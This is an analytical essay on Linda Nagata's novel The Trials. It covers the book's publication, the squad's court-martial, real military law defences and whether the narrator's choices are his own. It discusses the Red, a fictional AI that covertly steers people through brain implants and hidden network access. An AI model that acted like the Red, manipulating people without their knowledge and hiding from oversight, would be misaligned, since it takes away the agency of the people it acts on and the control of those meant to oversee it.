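# Linda Nagata's The Trials: who is responsible when an AI influences soldiers

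## The novel, its soldiers and the events behind the trial

*The Trials* is a military science fiction novel by the American writer Linda Nagata. Saga Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published it on 18 August 2015 as the second book of the Red trilogy, between *The Red: First Light* and *Going Dark*. Its narrator, Lieutenant James Shelley of the US Army, belonged to a squad of soldiers with wired-up brains who seized an American billionaire without authorisation and flew her abroad to stand trial. The army is now trying the survivors. An artificial intelligence of unknown origin, which Shelley calls the Red, has been operating in the implants in his head, and he cannot tell how much of what he did was its doing.

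Nagata was born in 1960, lives in Hawaii, and published her first story in 1987. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Nagata, Linda* classes her early work as hard science fiction, which tries to keep its technology plausible. Her first novel, *The Bohr Maker* (1995), won a Locus Award, and her novella "Goddesses" won a Nebula.

### How the book came out

Nagata published *First Light* in 2013 through her own Mythic Island Press. It was shortlisted for the Nebula Award, the first self-published novel to be so according to Gizmodo's *Nebula-nominated author Linda Nagata is here to answer questions!*, and she planned to self-publish the sequel too. Nagata wrote in a blog update of 31 March 2014 that the manuscript, then called *The Red: Trials*, needed only a last read-through and a copyedit, and that she planned to launch it on 20 May. Nagata (2014) showed readers the cover and jacket copy in *First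 Glimpse* on 4 May. The copy, which Saga later reused almost word for word, already included the trilogy's main question of whether Shelley's choices are his own or the Red makes them for him, followed by "does it even matter?" when millions of lives are at stake.

The novel did not appear in May 2014 as planned. Nagata (2014) explained that September, in *An Offer I Couldn't Refuse*, that her agent had read *First Light*, loved it, and asked to auction it together with the sequel and a third novel, not yet written. On 18 November, in a post listing her award-eligible work for the year, Nagata wrote that Saga Press would publish *The Trials* in 2015. Some catalogues date the novel to 2014, presumably because of the abandoned May launch, but no edition came out before August 2015.

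Saga issued a lightly revised *First Light* in June 2015 and *Going Dark* that November. Nagata had kept the British rights and released her own UK ebook of *The Trials* in September, with the same story and a different cover. According to a note dated 21 February 2025 on her page for the first novel, *The Red*, the Saga editions had recently gone out of print and the rights for North America and some other markets had returned to her. She now sells the ebooks under her own imprint, as she had planned to do with *The Trials* eleven years earlier.

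### How a linked soldier works

A linked combat squad, or LCS, is an army unit whose soldiers stay in electronic contact with each other and with distant handlers. At the start of *First Light*, Shelley sourly tells a new sergeant that the army wires up people because a combat robot costs $10 million and a clever human soldier costs $250,000.

Every LCS soldier has microbeads implanted in the brain. Some are chemical sensors that monitor the brain's state, and others prompt it to produce neurochemicals. The soldier also wears a skullcap, which looks like an athlete's cap but contains a mesh of fine wires. The cap reads the sensors and switches the other beads on and off. In the opening chapter, available on BingeBooks' *Trials* page, Shelley says the cap can "affect the way we feel." He doesn't say it can plant a belief or issue an order. Still, a device that can dull fear or grief can influence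 what a person does next, and the soldiers come to depend on it. The army used to collect the caps before soldiers went on leave but no longer does, and Shelley thinks that taking them from his squad now would endanger the soldiers' mental health.

Shelley's version of the skullcap, the skullnet, is a mesh of sensor threads implanted on the surface of his skull, with a simple AI that monitors and steadies his brain activity. It has no off switch and, unlike a skullcap, can't be removed without surgery. It also works without his asking. Early in the novel, his hands begin to shake at the thought of watching footage of his friends' deaths. An icon lights up at the edge of his vision, and the AI adjusts his brain chemistry until the panic eases. By the third book, *Going Dark*, the skullnet can also detect a few well-practised intentions. In the opening, which appears on Simon & Schuster's page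 for the book, Shelley thinks the command to move out, and the skullnet recognises the neural pattern and speaks the words to his squad in a synthetic copy of his voice.

This makes Shelley an odd narrator. Fantasy Literature's reviewer of the first novel, *The Red*, had trouble empathising with a man whose emotions are chemically managed throughout. That is a reasonable complaint about the reading experience. The same chemical management makes Shelley's case hard to judge, since neither he nor the reader can compare him with an unadjusted version of himself.

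Shelley's overlay is a separate piece of equipment, made up of contact lenses, tiny audio buds in his ears, and an antenna tattooed as a gold line along his jaw. The lenses display maps, icons and the output of programs such as FaceValue, which studies people's faces for signs of deceit. The overlay also records everything Shelley sees and hears in a file that belongs to the army, and a filmmaker he has never identified edits the material into a popular reality show called *Linked Combat Squad*. The whole mission for which he is on trial is therefore on video, and much of the public has watched it.

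On patrol, the link sends what Shelley sees and hears to the army's remote handlers, known collectively as Guidance. They also watch the ground through a surveillance drone that the soldiers call an angel. Guidance advises the soldiers but does not steer them. In Nagata's short story *Codename: Delphi*, Shelley's handler warns a lieutenant five thousand miles away to slow down before she walks into a booby trap, but the lieutenant refuses and keeps going. The story helps correct a common belief outside the squads that Guidance runs LCS soldiers like machines. The only equipment that can move a body by itself is the exoskeleton, a powered frame of titanium struts nicknamed the "dead sister". If its wearer dies while the frame still has power, it can walk the corpse back to a safe zone.

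While Shelley is in custody, Guidance still opens a link to his overlay at least once a day to upload the recordings. This alarms his uncle Brandon, a civilian lawyer on the defence team, who had understood that the security arrangements allowed no connection at all. Guidance was supposed to be worried about a hack, and something other than the army might also be able to use the link.

### The Red, and how Shelley met it

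The Red runs on a million servers across what the novels call the Cloud. It is almost impossible to detect, and with enough time it can reach anything on the network. Nobody in *The Trials* knows where it came from. Shelley repeats the speculation that it began as a marketing AI, which may have had a secret back door that an American defence contractor built to give it access to everything. A marketing origin would fit how the Red works, since it gets people to do things while they believe the idea was theirs, but Nagata leaves this as rumour.

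At the start of *First Light*, Shelley commands a small outpost in the African Sahel, fighting a war that he believes defence contractors arranged to keep themselves in business. He first experiences the AI's influence as a feeling that warns him of danger before any instrument detects it. Specialist Matthew Ransom, the most devout of his soldiers, decides that God whispers in the lieutenant's ear and calls him King David, after the biblical king whom no enemy could harm. Shelley privately suspects that someone has hacked the system, though no diagnostic finds a fault.

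His suspicion is close to the truth. *Someone to watch over us* (Nicoll, 2015) recounts that Shelley's superiors investigate the hunches and conclude that something has subverted his implants and is sending him messages he is not consciously aware of. The Red needs only the army's hardware to do this. Shelley feels an urge to get out of the way, which he cannot distinguish from good instincts. He also has good reason to trust the warnings, because they keep his soldiers alive.

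### From Coma Day to the First Light mission

Shelley loses his legs in an attack he seemed to know was coming. The army fits him with robotic ones wired into his nervous system and puts him in a new unit. Then, on Coma Day, seven improvised nuclear devices destroy data exchanges across the United States. The Cloud shatters, the economy collapses, and a great many people die. Thelma Sheridan had the data centres bombed in the hope of destroying the Red, the AI that ran in them, though the attack looks like terrorism. She is a dragon, the trilogy's word for a member of the very rich class that holds political power. The Red survives in what is left of the network. Nicoll found Sheridan's method needlessly dramatic and likely to bring on congressional investigations.

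More devices turn up in cities, rigged to explode if anyone disturbs them. The codes to disarm them are in Black Cross, an underground Cold War facility, and Shelley's squad fights its way in and gets them. The press makes Shelley a hero, the Lion of Black Cross. Sheridan is not prosecuted, because people above the squad in the chain of command are protecting her.

The squad responds with the First Light mission, which gives the first novel its name. Led by Colonel Steven Kendrick and sponsored by a private firm, the soldiers seize Sheridan and fly her to Niamey, the capital of Niger, to face trial. Ransom is shot dead, and Kendrick dies slowly of his wounds. A mercenary working for a man named Carl Vanda kidnaps Lissa, the woman Shelley loves, to gain leverage over him. The scheme fails, and Lissa burns to death in the sky above the Atlantic. The squad's seven survivors, whom the media call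 the Apocalypse Squad, choose to fly home and face the army.

Shelley explains his part in these events in two ways, and both may be true. He says he went on the mission because he thought it was right, and he also believes that the Red "hacked into my head—and rewrote the plotline of my life."

### What happens in *The Trials*

The novel opens five months after the squad lands in Washington. Shelley, Sergeants Jaynie Vasquez and Aaron Nolan, Specialists Vanessa Harvey, Samuel Tuttle and Jayden Moon, and Private Mandy Flynn face charges that include murder and kidnapping, and they could be sentenced to death. They refuse the excuse their lawyers have prepared because they came home to expose the officials who protected Sheridan. Browning's *The Trials by Linda Nagata* describes how Shelley has lost his sixth sense, the voice that used to warn him, and spends his time in jail wondering how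 much of the past year was his own idea. Outside, tens of thousands of people who have seen the show rally on the National Mall to demand the squad's release. After the court-martial, the president pardons all seven because, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Trials* (2015), public opinion is overwhelmingly on their side.

After his discharge from the army, Shelley goes back to New York, where he meets Delphi, his former handler. Nagata spends this part of the book on what the war has done to him. Andrew Liptak, reviewing the trilogy in Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016), thought it one of the few times he had seen fiction deal with wartime trauma properly. Assassins then come after Shelley, who no longer seems to have the Red's protection, and he learns that other members of Sheridan's class still hold nuclear devices and are ready to use them.

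The squad reunites to work for the private firm that sponsored the First Light mission, which Publishers Weekly calls "a vigilante organization." The change of employer matters for any argument about blame, because on the First Light mission the soldiers could at least point to a colonel who gave the orders. Now they are civilians who have chosen to do violent work, and there is no army above them to answer for it.

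Their job is to prevent a second Coma Day by finding the remaining devices. The hunt takes them across the United States and over the Atlantic. The last device is in orbit, and Shelley goes up after it. Nagata prepares for this by mentioning earlier that the very rich have been building private space stations while ordinary people go broke in the wrecked economy. *Going Dark* begins eighteen months after Shelley, as he puts it, "fell back to Earth". By then Delphi and Jaynie, who have a fallen oligarch's fortune to live on, believe that he is dead.

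Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about its structure and pacing. Stefan Raets, in Reactor's *Apocalypse Squad* (2015), found the first hundred pages disappointing, with clumsy recaps of the earlier novel and legal proceedings as detailed as John Grisham's, though he thought the ending was spectacular enough to make a reader forget the slow start. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*, however, called the courtroom scenes the most gripping pages in the novel. Liptak thought it should almost have been three books and compared its parts to episodes of a television series. A reader's blog post, *'The Trials' by Linda Nagata* (2019), compared its changes of pace to a video call that freezes and then races to catch up, but still gave the book four stars out of five.

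Raets has a point about the recaps, since in the opening scene Shelley explains to his soldiers at length a situation they have all been living in for five months. The slow courtroom scenes are easier to defend. A trial makes people state on the record whom they hold responsible and why, which the characters don't have time to do while they are chasing a nuclear device.

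## The court-martial and the defence the squad refuses

The novel opens on the Friday before the trial, in a conference room in the federal courthouse in Washington. Shelley has talked the authorities into giving the squad ten minutes together without lawyers, their first such meeting in five months, though there are cameras in the corners. He tells the squad that defence counsel want all seven soldiers to testify that the late Colonel Kendrick drew them into a conspiracy through undue influence and controlled their thoughts through their skullcaps. The soldiers would then claim lack of mental responsibility, the insanity defence in US military law. Shelley says this defence could get them a not-guilty verdict and a medical discharge.

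If they refuse, they risk life in prison or execution. In the novel's text, which BingeBooks reproduces, all seven face charges of conspiracy, multiple murders, aggravated assault, robbery of more than $500 and kidnapping, plus one under the general article, which covers conduct that harms good order and discipline. Shelley faces an extra charge of destroying military property, because he was present when Kendrick wrecked an army helicopter. Treason is not on the list, although the reviewer for Lightspeed wrote that it was the charge. It would be hard to prove, since the US Constitution limits it to making war on the United States or helping its enemies.

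The other six soldiers turn the offer down within minutes. The prosecutor, whom the military calls trial counsel, is furious that before the soldiers had spoken to their own lawyers, Shelley told them that accepting meant crucifying Kendrick. Her complaint is fair, because Shelley outranks the soldiers he was advising and had already made up his own mind. He later admits to his uncle Brandon that they are acting against their own interests.

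The judge, Colonel Monteiro, sympathises with trial counsel but refuses to try Shelley separately. She has orders to finish quickly, and there is probably no money for a second trial. A real defence team would challenge those orders, because military law forbids commanders to pressure a court, a practice known as unlawful command influence. The NetMassimo blog's reviewer, in *'The Trials' by Linda Nagata*, wondered how any judge could be impartial when the political interests at stake reach up to the president, and Monteiro's orders raise that problem from the start.

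### Whether Kendrick controlled them

The lawyers argue that the devices alter the soldiers' minds, that Kendrick used the devices to make the soldiers carry out the mission, and that people controlled in this way are not responsible for what they do.

Shelley accepts that the devices alter how soldiers feel but denies that they take over decisions. When he hears that trial counsel thinks skullcaps interfere with self-determination, he replies that they "don't work that way." Mood and decision are harder to separate than he suggests. But if an adjusted mood were enough to excuse a soldier, it would excuse almost everything a linked squad does, including the missions the army awards medals for.

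The claim about Kendrick is the weakest part of the argument, and the soldiers reject it as a lie about a dead man they admired. Shelley thinks they followed the colonel because he had picked each of them for personality traits that included a strong sense of justice and loyalty to the group. A commander who recruits people likely to agree with him influences what they do, but he doesn't alter their brains, and courts don't excuse conspirators because of how the ringleader selected them.

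Nobody in the room disputes that a soldier under someone else's control would be blameless, but the squad is angry about how the court wants to use that principle. Both sides' lawyers are under heavy pressure to keep the trial narrow. When Shelley complains that they don't want to examine the chain of responsibility above the squad, Jaynie Vasquez interrupts with "Lack of responsibility," using the name of the insanity defence to accuse the officials who protected Thelma Sheridan.

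The squad came home to expose those officials, and the insanity defence would wreck that plan for a further reason that the soldiers never spell out. Their main evidence against their superiors is their own account of what they knew and why they acted. If they swear that Kendrick was controlling their thoughts, anyone they accuse can reply that the accusation came from Kendrick too. The trial would also become an argument among doctors about the seven soldiers' brains, and nobody would need to ask who had kept Sheridan out of court.

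The lawyers are exploiting the common prejudice that LCS soldiers are soulless automatons. Raets thought the contrast between that belief and Shelley's very human trauma was one of the strongest things in the novels. The prejudice is also why the offer offends the squad so much. To accept it, they would have to confirm in public the thing they most resent hearing.

Shelley's position is more awkward than his soldiers'. He is sure that Colonel Kendrick didn't control him, but he can't say the same of the Red. If the lawyers had named the Red instead of Kendrick, he would have had to take their argument seriously, though he doesn't mention this at the meeting.

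### Which military rules would fit

In *Mission Complete*, an interview about the trilogy, Nagata told Liptak that the idea of writing a court-martial intimidated her. She relied mainly on the Manual for Courts-Martial, the US government's book of procedure and offences, and on transcripts from the trial of Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of secret documents to WikiLeaks. That trial was under way while Nagata wrote her opening section. She found the case very different from the one she had in mind but extremely useful for procedure and courtroom language.

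The 2012 edition of the Manual was in force at the time. Most of the rules that matter to Shelley's squad are the same in substance in the 2024 edition, with one large exception.

| Rule | Test in the 2012 edition | Who must prove it | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of mental responsibility | A severe mental disease or defect left the accused unable to appreciate the nature and quality, or the wrongfulness, of the act | The accused, by clear and convincing evidence | Same |
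| Capacity to stand trial | The accused can understand the proceedings and cooperate intelligently in the defence | The law presumes capacity; the trial stops if incapacity is more likely than not | Same |
| Obedience to orders | The accused acted under orders, did not know they were unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense would not have known | Once there is some evidence for it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt | Same |
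| Duress | The accused reasonably feared immediate death or serious injury to himself or another innocent person and had no other way out; no defence to killing an innocent person | As for obedience to orders | Same |
| Guilty pleas | No guilty plea to an offence that could carry the death penalty | Not applicable | The bar applies only where death is the mandatory sentence |

Shelley tells the squad that the court will automatically enter a plea of not guilty because this is a death-penalty case. The prosecution will then have to prove everything step by step in public. He was correct under the 2012 edition, but Congress has since limited the bar on guilty pleas to offences with a mandatory death sentence. Murder is not one of them, so a squad on trial today could plead guilty, and a government that wanted a short trial would have good reason to offer it a deal.

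Lack of mental responsibility fits the squad much less well than the lawyers suggest. It requires a severe mental disease or defect, and a working skullcap is neither. It also depends on what the accused could understand. Until 1986, military courts would also excuse someone who understood that an act was wrong but could not keep himself from doing it. Congress removed that part of the test in the reforms that followed the acquittal of John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. That change leaves almost no argument for a soldier who knew exactly what he was doing while somebody else supplied the urge to do it.

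Even if the squad won on this ground, they would be held in a secure facility, with a hearing within forty days. If the offence was violent, they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that their release would not endanger others. Shelley doesn't mention this when he tells his soldiers about a medical discharge.

Involuntary intoxication, a related defence that military courts recognise, comes closer to the squad's situation. It covers an accused who took a substance through force, trickery or ignorance of its effects, and it doesn't require a mental illness. In *United States v. MacDonald* (2014), the military's highest court considered a soldier who had stabbed a sleeping comrade to death while taking varenicline, a prescription drug for quitting smoking. The court set aside his murder conviction, partly because the trial judge had not told the panel, the military equivalent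 of a jury, that it could consider involuntary intoxication. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a hacked implant which releases neurochemicals is no different from a drug. But the accused must still have been unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong, and Shelley followed a complicated plan and can explain his reasons.

A person is also not guilty if his act was involuntary. The same court accepted this principle in *United States v. Torres* (2015), in which an airman charged with assaulting his wife attributed the assault to an epileptic seizure. This defence might help an LCS soldier whose powered exoskeleton swung his arm for him, but it would not help one who spent hours flying a prisoner across an ocean.

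Obedience and duress are weaker defences. Open Letters Monthly described the squad as acting on the orders of both their superior and the Red, but the Red has no rank and, as far as Shelley can tell, it gives him feelings instead of commands. Kendrick did have rank, but an ordinary soldier would surely suspect that an order to abduct an American civilian and fly her to a foreign court was unlawful, and the squad knew that the mission was unauthorised. Duress requires a threat, and a person cannot act out of fear of an influence he doesn't know about. The kidnapping of Lissa was a threat, but Carl Vanda's man used it against the squad, and Shelley did not give in.

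These rules cover an accused who was ill, drugged, deceived about his orders or frightened, but not a clear-headed soldier whose wishes someone else has quietly adjusted. The defence would probably have failed, so the squad members lose less by refusing it than they believe.

### The oath as a defence

Shelley proposes a defence based on the oath every American soldier takes to defend the Constitution against all enemies, foreign and domestic. The squad will argue that Sheridan and the people who sheltered her are domestic enemies, and will push the judge to look at everyone in the chain of command who helped her, up to the president if necessary. Shelley admits that a competent attorney would call him an amateur and an optimist. Jaynie asks whether he wants to burn everything down, and he says no.

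The attorney would be right. The Manual does not list the oath as a defence. The closest defence it offers is that an act is justified if it is the proper performance of a legal duty, so the squad would have to show that the oath gave them a duty to seize Sheridan. But the Posse Comitatus Act forbids using the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The oath also does not let a lieutenant decide who counts as an enemy, and the version that enlisted soldiers take includes a promise to obey the president and their officers.

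The army has tried a man who made a similar argument. In 1994 Captain Lawrence Rockwood, an intelligence officer with the American force in Haiti, became convinced that prisoners in the national penitentiary were in danger and that his superiors were doing nothing about it, so he left his post to inspect the prison himself. At his court-martial he argued that he had a duty to act, but the panel convicted him, and the military's highest court upheld the conviction in 1999. Shelley's squad would have a much harder time, because Rockwood had not killed or abducted anyone.

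The squad's position still has some merit. The rules assume that a soldier who discovers a crime can report it to somebody who will act, but the people who should have prosecuted Sheridan for arranging the nuclear bombing of her own country were protecting her. If a legal system has no answer to that situation, it has a gap. But a court-martial is a poor place to fill it, because the panel has to decide whether these seven soldiers committed these offences, and the soldiers say they did.

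The squad might not be allowed to explain why they did it until after they had been convicted. In January 2013 the judge in Manning's case, Colonel Denise Lind, excluded most evidence of Manning's motives until sentencing. Nagata was working from the transcripts of that trial, and Monteiro could make the same ruling. The soldiers' best hope would then be a panel that sympathised with them enough to acquit despite the evidence, which it has the power to do.

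Shelley's wish for a public record is also harder to satisfy than he expects. The journalist Alexa O'Brien, in *Official Court Docket*, describes the Manning trial as secret in practice. The public could not see the filings or rulings during the trial, and the official record came out seven months after it ended, still incomplete. The transcripts Nagata used existed because the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, had raised donations to pay for a stenographer.

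### Skullcaps in court and the fear of a psychiatric ward

Before the trial starts, trial counsel asks Monteiro to ban skullcaps while the court is sitting, arguing that they interfere with individual self-determination. Major Kelso Ogawa, the lead defence lawyer, asks Shelley how a ban would affect the case. Shelley calls it a deliberate attempt to debilitate his squad. Guidance is preparing a formal response, and Monteiro promises a ruling by the end of the day.

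The request is risky for the prosecution. If a skullcap takes away a soldier's self-determination in a courtroom, it presumably also did so during the First Light mission, when the soldiers wore the same equipment. Trial counsel would be giving the defence the first premise of the argument the squad has just refused to make. She could reply that she only wants the panel to hear the soldiers' own words, but she would then have to explain why soldiers wearing skullcaps could act for themselves on the mission but cannot speak for themselves in court.

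American courts have faced a version of this problem with drugs. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of a man the state had forced to take a heavy dose of an antipsychotic during his trial. The justices worried that the drug had affected how he looked to the jury, what he said and how well he could follow events. The prosecution could cite the case to argue that brain-altering treatment can distort a trial. The defence could cite it too, because it protects an accused person from a state that changes his mental condition for the trial without good reason. Since the soldiers depend on the caps, removing the caps might also leave some soldiers unable to help their lawyers.

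That would raise the question of whether they were fit for trial, which Shelley has his own reasons to avoid. He has already asked his uncle to keep quiet about a possible route for the Red into his overlay, because Guidance would remove his skullnet and overlay if it suspected an intrusion. After Brandon leaves the room, Shelley thinks of a worse danger: if trial counsel learned that something had hacked his head, she could ask the court to declare him mentally incompetent. The diagnosis might then extend to the whole squad, and the government could cancel the trial and lock all seven in a psychiatric ward for good.

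He is right that the law allows indefinite detention of this kind. When a military judge finds an accused incompetent, the attorney general can hold him in hospital for up to four months to see whether he is likely to recover, and for longer if he is. If he doesn't recover, a federal court can keep him there for as long as it considers him dangerous. But competence depends on the accused's condition at the time of the trial, so a past intrusion would not make Shelley incompetent, and he understands the charges well enough to explain them to others. An honest judge would probably reject the motion, though Shelley has little reason to expect an honest process.

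Nobody settles the matter with a lie detector, although Shelley has one in his eyes, an app called FaceValue. He runs it on his soldiers during the meeting, and it finds no deceit. In the opening of *Going Dark*, which Nagata has posted on her website, he says that lies don't work in his new unit because everyone runs the app. Raets, who calls it "FaceApp", would have preferred the novel without it, and argued that a foolproof lie detector would change society far more than it does in the book.

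The objection is a good one, and the law answers only a small part of it. Military courts have long refused to admit lie-detector results, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), so Monteiro might keep FaceValue out of evidence. That doesn't explain why police, employers and voters haven't reorganised their lives around it. In any case, the app would be of limited use on the question of control. It can show that a soldier is sincere, but a soldier whose motives someone had secretly altered would sincerely say that they were his own.

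### The verdict and the pardon

The panel almost certainly convicts the squad on at least one charge. Publishers Weekly places the president's pardon after the court-martial, and Lightspeed's reviewer wrote that the soldiers "are ultimately pardoned for their crimes". Acquitted soldiers would have little need of a pardon. The order of events in the reviews also makes a pardon before the verdict unlikely, though a president can grant one, as Donald Trump did in 2019 for Major Mathew Golsteyn, who was awaiting trial for murder. Neither review gives the counts or the sentence.

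A pardon removes the punishment. It does not erase the conviction, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in the New York City Bar Association's report on pardoned war criminals (2023). A pardon also does not settle whether the person did wrong. Duke University's *The Behenna Pardon* (2019) describes how Lieutenant Michael Behenna shot dead an Iraqi detainee during an unauthorised interrogation in 2008 and claimed self-defence at his court-martial. Trump's pardon eleven years later left people asking whether the commander-in-chief was condoning the killing. The Supreme Court remarked in 1915 that accepting a pardon amounts to confessing guilt, but in 2021 a federal appeals court held that Clint Lorance, another pardoned army lieutenant, had not confessed by accepting his.

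Shelley's soldiers therefore go free without a ruling in their favour on the oath. The president pardons them because the public is on their side, which has no bearing on whether they were justified. The pardon doesn't settle how far the Red influenced them either, but it implies that they were responsible for what they did, since a soldier who was not mentally responsible would have no guilt to forgive. In that respect they get what they asked for when they refused the lawyers' offer. But the president heads the chain of command whose actions they wanted on the record, and a pardon does not require him to explain what anyone in it did for Sheridan.

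## Whether Shelley's choices are his own

The pardon sends Shelley home but doesn't explain why he went on the mission. Nagata (2015) posted the final jacket copy in *Archive for August, 2015* two weeks before publication, and it still leaves open whether Shelley or the Red makes his choices, and whether the answer matters.

Shelley's choices can be influenced by an AI and still be his own, just as someone whose friend talks them into changing jobs still makes that choice themselves. Whether a choice is his depends largely on how the influence works. Some influences give Shelley something to think about and leave the thinking to him, while others change what he does without going through his judgement, which philosophers call bypassing.

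Nagata told Liptak that Shelley faces questions of duty and fate and, in his own cynical way, is looking for answers. She didn't connect him with the academic debate about manipulation, so that connection is a reader's interpretation. It is still useful because the philosophers' standard example is a man whose brain someone else manipulates.

### How the Red, the army and Kendrick influence him

In the opening chapter of the first novel, which Nagata published as an excerpt, Shelley is on patrol when he becomes certain that something dangerous is close. His handler, Delphi, tells him the drone has detected nothing. One of his soldiers wants to fire a grenade at the rocks ahead, but Shelley refuses because a farm boy might be up there. He tries to send a dog forward, and when the dog won't go, he plans an approach and moves in. A fighter in a heat-masking suit is waiting with a grenade.

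This kind of warning influences Shelley through his judgement. He treats the feeling as a tip and weighs it against the risk of killing a civilian. Delphi has been with him twice before when such a tip was right. But he feels the tip as a pounding heart and tense muscles, so it pressures him to act as well as informing him. If the Red also decides which dangers Shelley feels, it has considerable influence over where he walks.

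Changes of mood are different because they bypass Shelley's judgement. A few minutes later he shoots a fighter who looks like a teenager, and his skullcap prompts his brain to produce chemicals that distance him from what he has done. Back at the fort he tries to feel guilt or remorse, but there is none. "Guidance makes sure of that," he says. The skullcap has removed his guilt without giving him a reason to feel less guilty, and he would need that guilt to decide whether he should be doing this job.

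Bypassing isn't always bad for judgement, though. In *The Trials*, the skullnet calms Shelley's panic over the footage of his friends' deaths, and he then steels himself and opens the file. He probably decides better once the device has removed a fear that was getting in his way, whereas in the Sahel it removed a feeling that reflected something true. Raets called this supply of calm the "emo drip" and noted how dependent on it Shelley is. The army runs the drip, but the Red has used the same hardware, and Shelley might not be able to tell which of them was calming him.

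The Red can also leave Shelley's brain alone and arrange the world around him. Browning wrote that it creates or manipulates events, often small personal ones, to get particular outcomes. She quotes a passage from the novel about people who "want a chance to be a hero", which the Red allows them. In these cases, Shelley's judgement is unimpaired. If Sheridan did bomb the data centres and officials did protect her, his reasons for seizing her are just as good after he learns that the Red put him in a position to do it. They would be worse if the Red had created the emergency or hidden a better way of dealing with it. A person can choose sensibly among the options he sees and still do what another party wanted, if that party controlled which options he saw.

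Fame influences Shelley mostly through other people. The third episode of *Linked Combat Squad*, which covers the First Light mission, came out two nights before the squad's meeting, and he wonders what in it persuaded tens of thousands of people to come to Washington. He used his status as a hero to get the meeting, so the show gives him options that an unknown lieutenant wouldn't have. It also gives him a role, and Browning thought Shelley resented being a symbol of the people's struggle. The show might bypass his judgement by changing how he remembers the mission. While the episode is playing, he loses track of the room and feels as if he is back on the plane with his squad. If he watches enough of this, he may come to remember his reasons for the mission as the filmmaker edited them. He doesn't know who the filmmaker is, so he can't rule out that the Red is involved in the show too.

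People have steered Shelley too. As Nicoll recounts, he is in the army because he took a plea bargain after the government responded harshly to his first attempt at political activism. A threat of prison works through a person's judgement by making every other option worse. Such a threat is crude, but Shelley knows who threatened him and can resent it.

Kendrick's method was subtler: he chose soldiers for their loyalty and sense of justice. In the text on BingeBooks, Shelley says a story like this would normally have one or two soldiers sell out the others, but that Kendrick had ruled out that "tired plot device" in advance. Each soldier reasons as before, and the colonel gets the result he wanted because he knew how they reasoned. Lightspeed's reviewer thought the Red seemed to have selected Shelley in much the same way. The soldiers know that Kendrick chose them and roughly why, but Shelley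 can only guess why the Red chose him.

### The concealed uploads

The influences are hard to separate in practice, and an exchange between Shelley and his uncle Brandon shows why. When Brandon hands him a tablet, Shelley hunches over it "like an addict over his next fix" and is annoyed to find it has no network connection. He objects that Guidance still has access to him through the daily uploads. From Brandon's reaction, he learns that the uploads aren't supposed to be happening, and both men realise the Red might be able to use the same link. Shelley begs his uncle to say nothing. Brandon thinks someone should report it and leaves without promising anything, but Shelley trusts him to keep quiet.

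Shelley wishes he had never mentioned the uploads and can't work out why he did. "I question my own motives," he says, even though he knows the Red hasn't been active in his head for months.

Shelley may simply have mentioned the uploads out of annoyance. He wanted the tablet connected, and the uploads showed that the ban on connections was already being broken. The Red had no obvious reason to make him mention them, since telling a lawyer put its possible access to his head at risk.

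Shelley has more reason to suspect what he does next. If the Red is using the link, it needs him to hide the uploads, and he pleads for silence before he gives any reason for it. He first says that the link isn't hurting anything, then that Guidance would take out his skullnet and overlay. He thinks of the risk that the court might find him incompetent only after Brandon has gone. A man rationalising an urge that came from somewhere else might well produce his reasons in that order, but so might a man who sees a danger before he can put it into words. The reasons aren't bad ones either, since Shelley depends on the skullnet and would want to keep it even if the Red had never existed.

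Thinking harder won't settle whether Shelley's choices are his own. If he reported the link to prove his independence, he could wonder who had given him that idea too. At some point he has to consider whether acting on a thought is sensible, not where it came from, and he judges this badly. He has no idea whether the link is harmless. His overlay is also recording the conversation in which he asks for secrecy, and the recording will go out with the next upload. He is counting on Guidance not to look at it for a while.

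### Five months without the voice

Shelley's time in jail is a rough test of whether his convictions are his own. The warnings have stopped, so if the Red had been supplying his convictions as well as his hunches, the convictions should have faded. But his have lasted. He turns down an excuse that could save his life, and he still wants to expose the people who protected Sheridan.

Shelley's history also supports the view that his choices are his own. He was a protester before the army put anything in his head, and the footage of the rally reminds him how certain he once felt that such a crowd must bring change. His uncle Brandon's reaction suggests the opposite. Brandon tells Shelley that he doesn't know who Shelley is any more and that he preferred the cynical kid to the true believer. But an uncle might say that about anyone who had come back from a war.

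The other six soldiers are something like a control group, though a poor one. Nothing in the opening suggests that any of them had Shelley's hunches, yet they went on the same mission and refuse the same excuse. But Kendrick chose them for qualities that would lead them to do this, and Shelley has just told them what he thinks of the offer.

The experiment has worse problems. Shelley says he knows that the Red is inactive, but he can observe only that the warnings have stopped, which could be because he faces fewer ambushes in a cell. The daily link is still open, and the skullnet is still adjusting his moods. Even if the Red had withdrawn completely, that would only rule out control from moment to moment. A year of its guidance could have changed what Shelley cares about, and that change could outlast the guidance.

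Shelley's actions after the pardon are better evidence that his choices are his own. He goes after the remaining nuclear devices even though, as Publishers Weekly noted, the Red has apparently stopped protecting him from assassins. The Red may have arranged the hunt, but it is harder to believe that it is also making him willing to go when it doesn't warn him of attempts on his life.

### Pereboom's four cases

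The American philosopher Derk Pereboom devised the best-known version of the manipulation argument. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determine all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* lays it out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person whom someone has manipulated into an act, in the way these cases describe, is not responsible for it, even if he meets every condition that compatibilists set.
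2. A person whom ordinary causes determine to act differs in no relevant way from the manipulated person.
3. Therefore nobody whom earlier causes determine to act is responsible for the act.

Pereboom defends the premises with four versions of a murder, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly. Pereboom's original version has them do this by radio from moment to moment, while in a later version they press a button that makes Plum more selfish just before he thinks the matter over. In the second case, they programme him at the start of his life to become a man who will kill White in these circumstances. In the third, his community brings him up to be that selfish. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a world where the past determines the future, and nobody manipulates him. Pereboom argues that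 no step from one case to the next makes a moral difference, so if Plum is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the fourth. He argues that the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible in any of the four is that causes beyond his control produced what he did.

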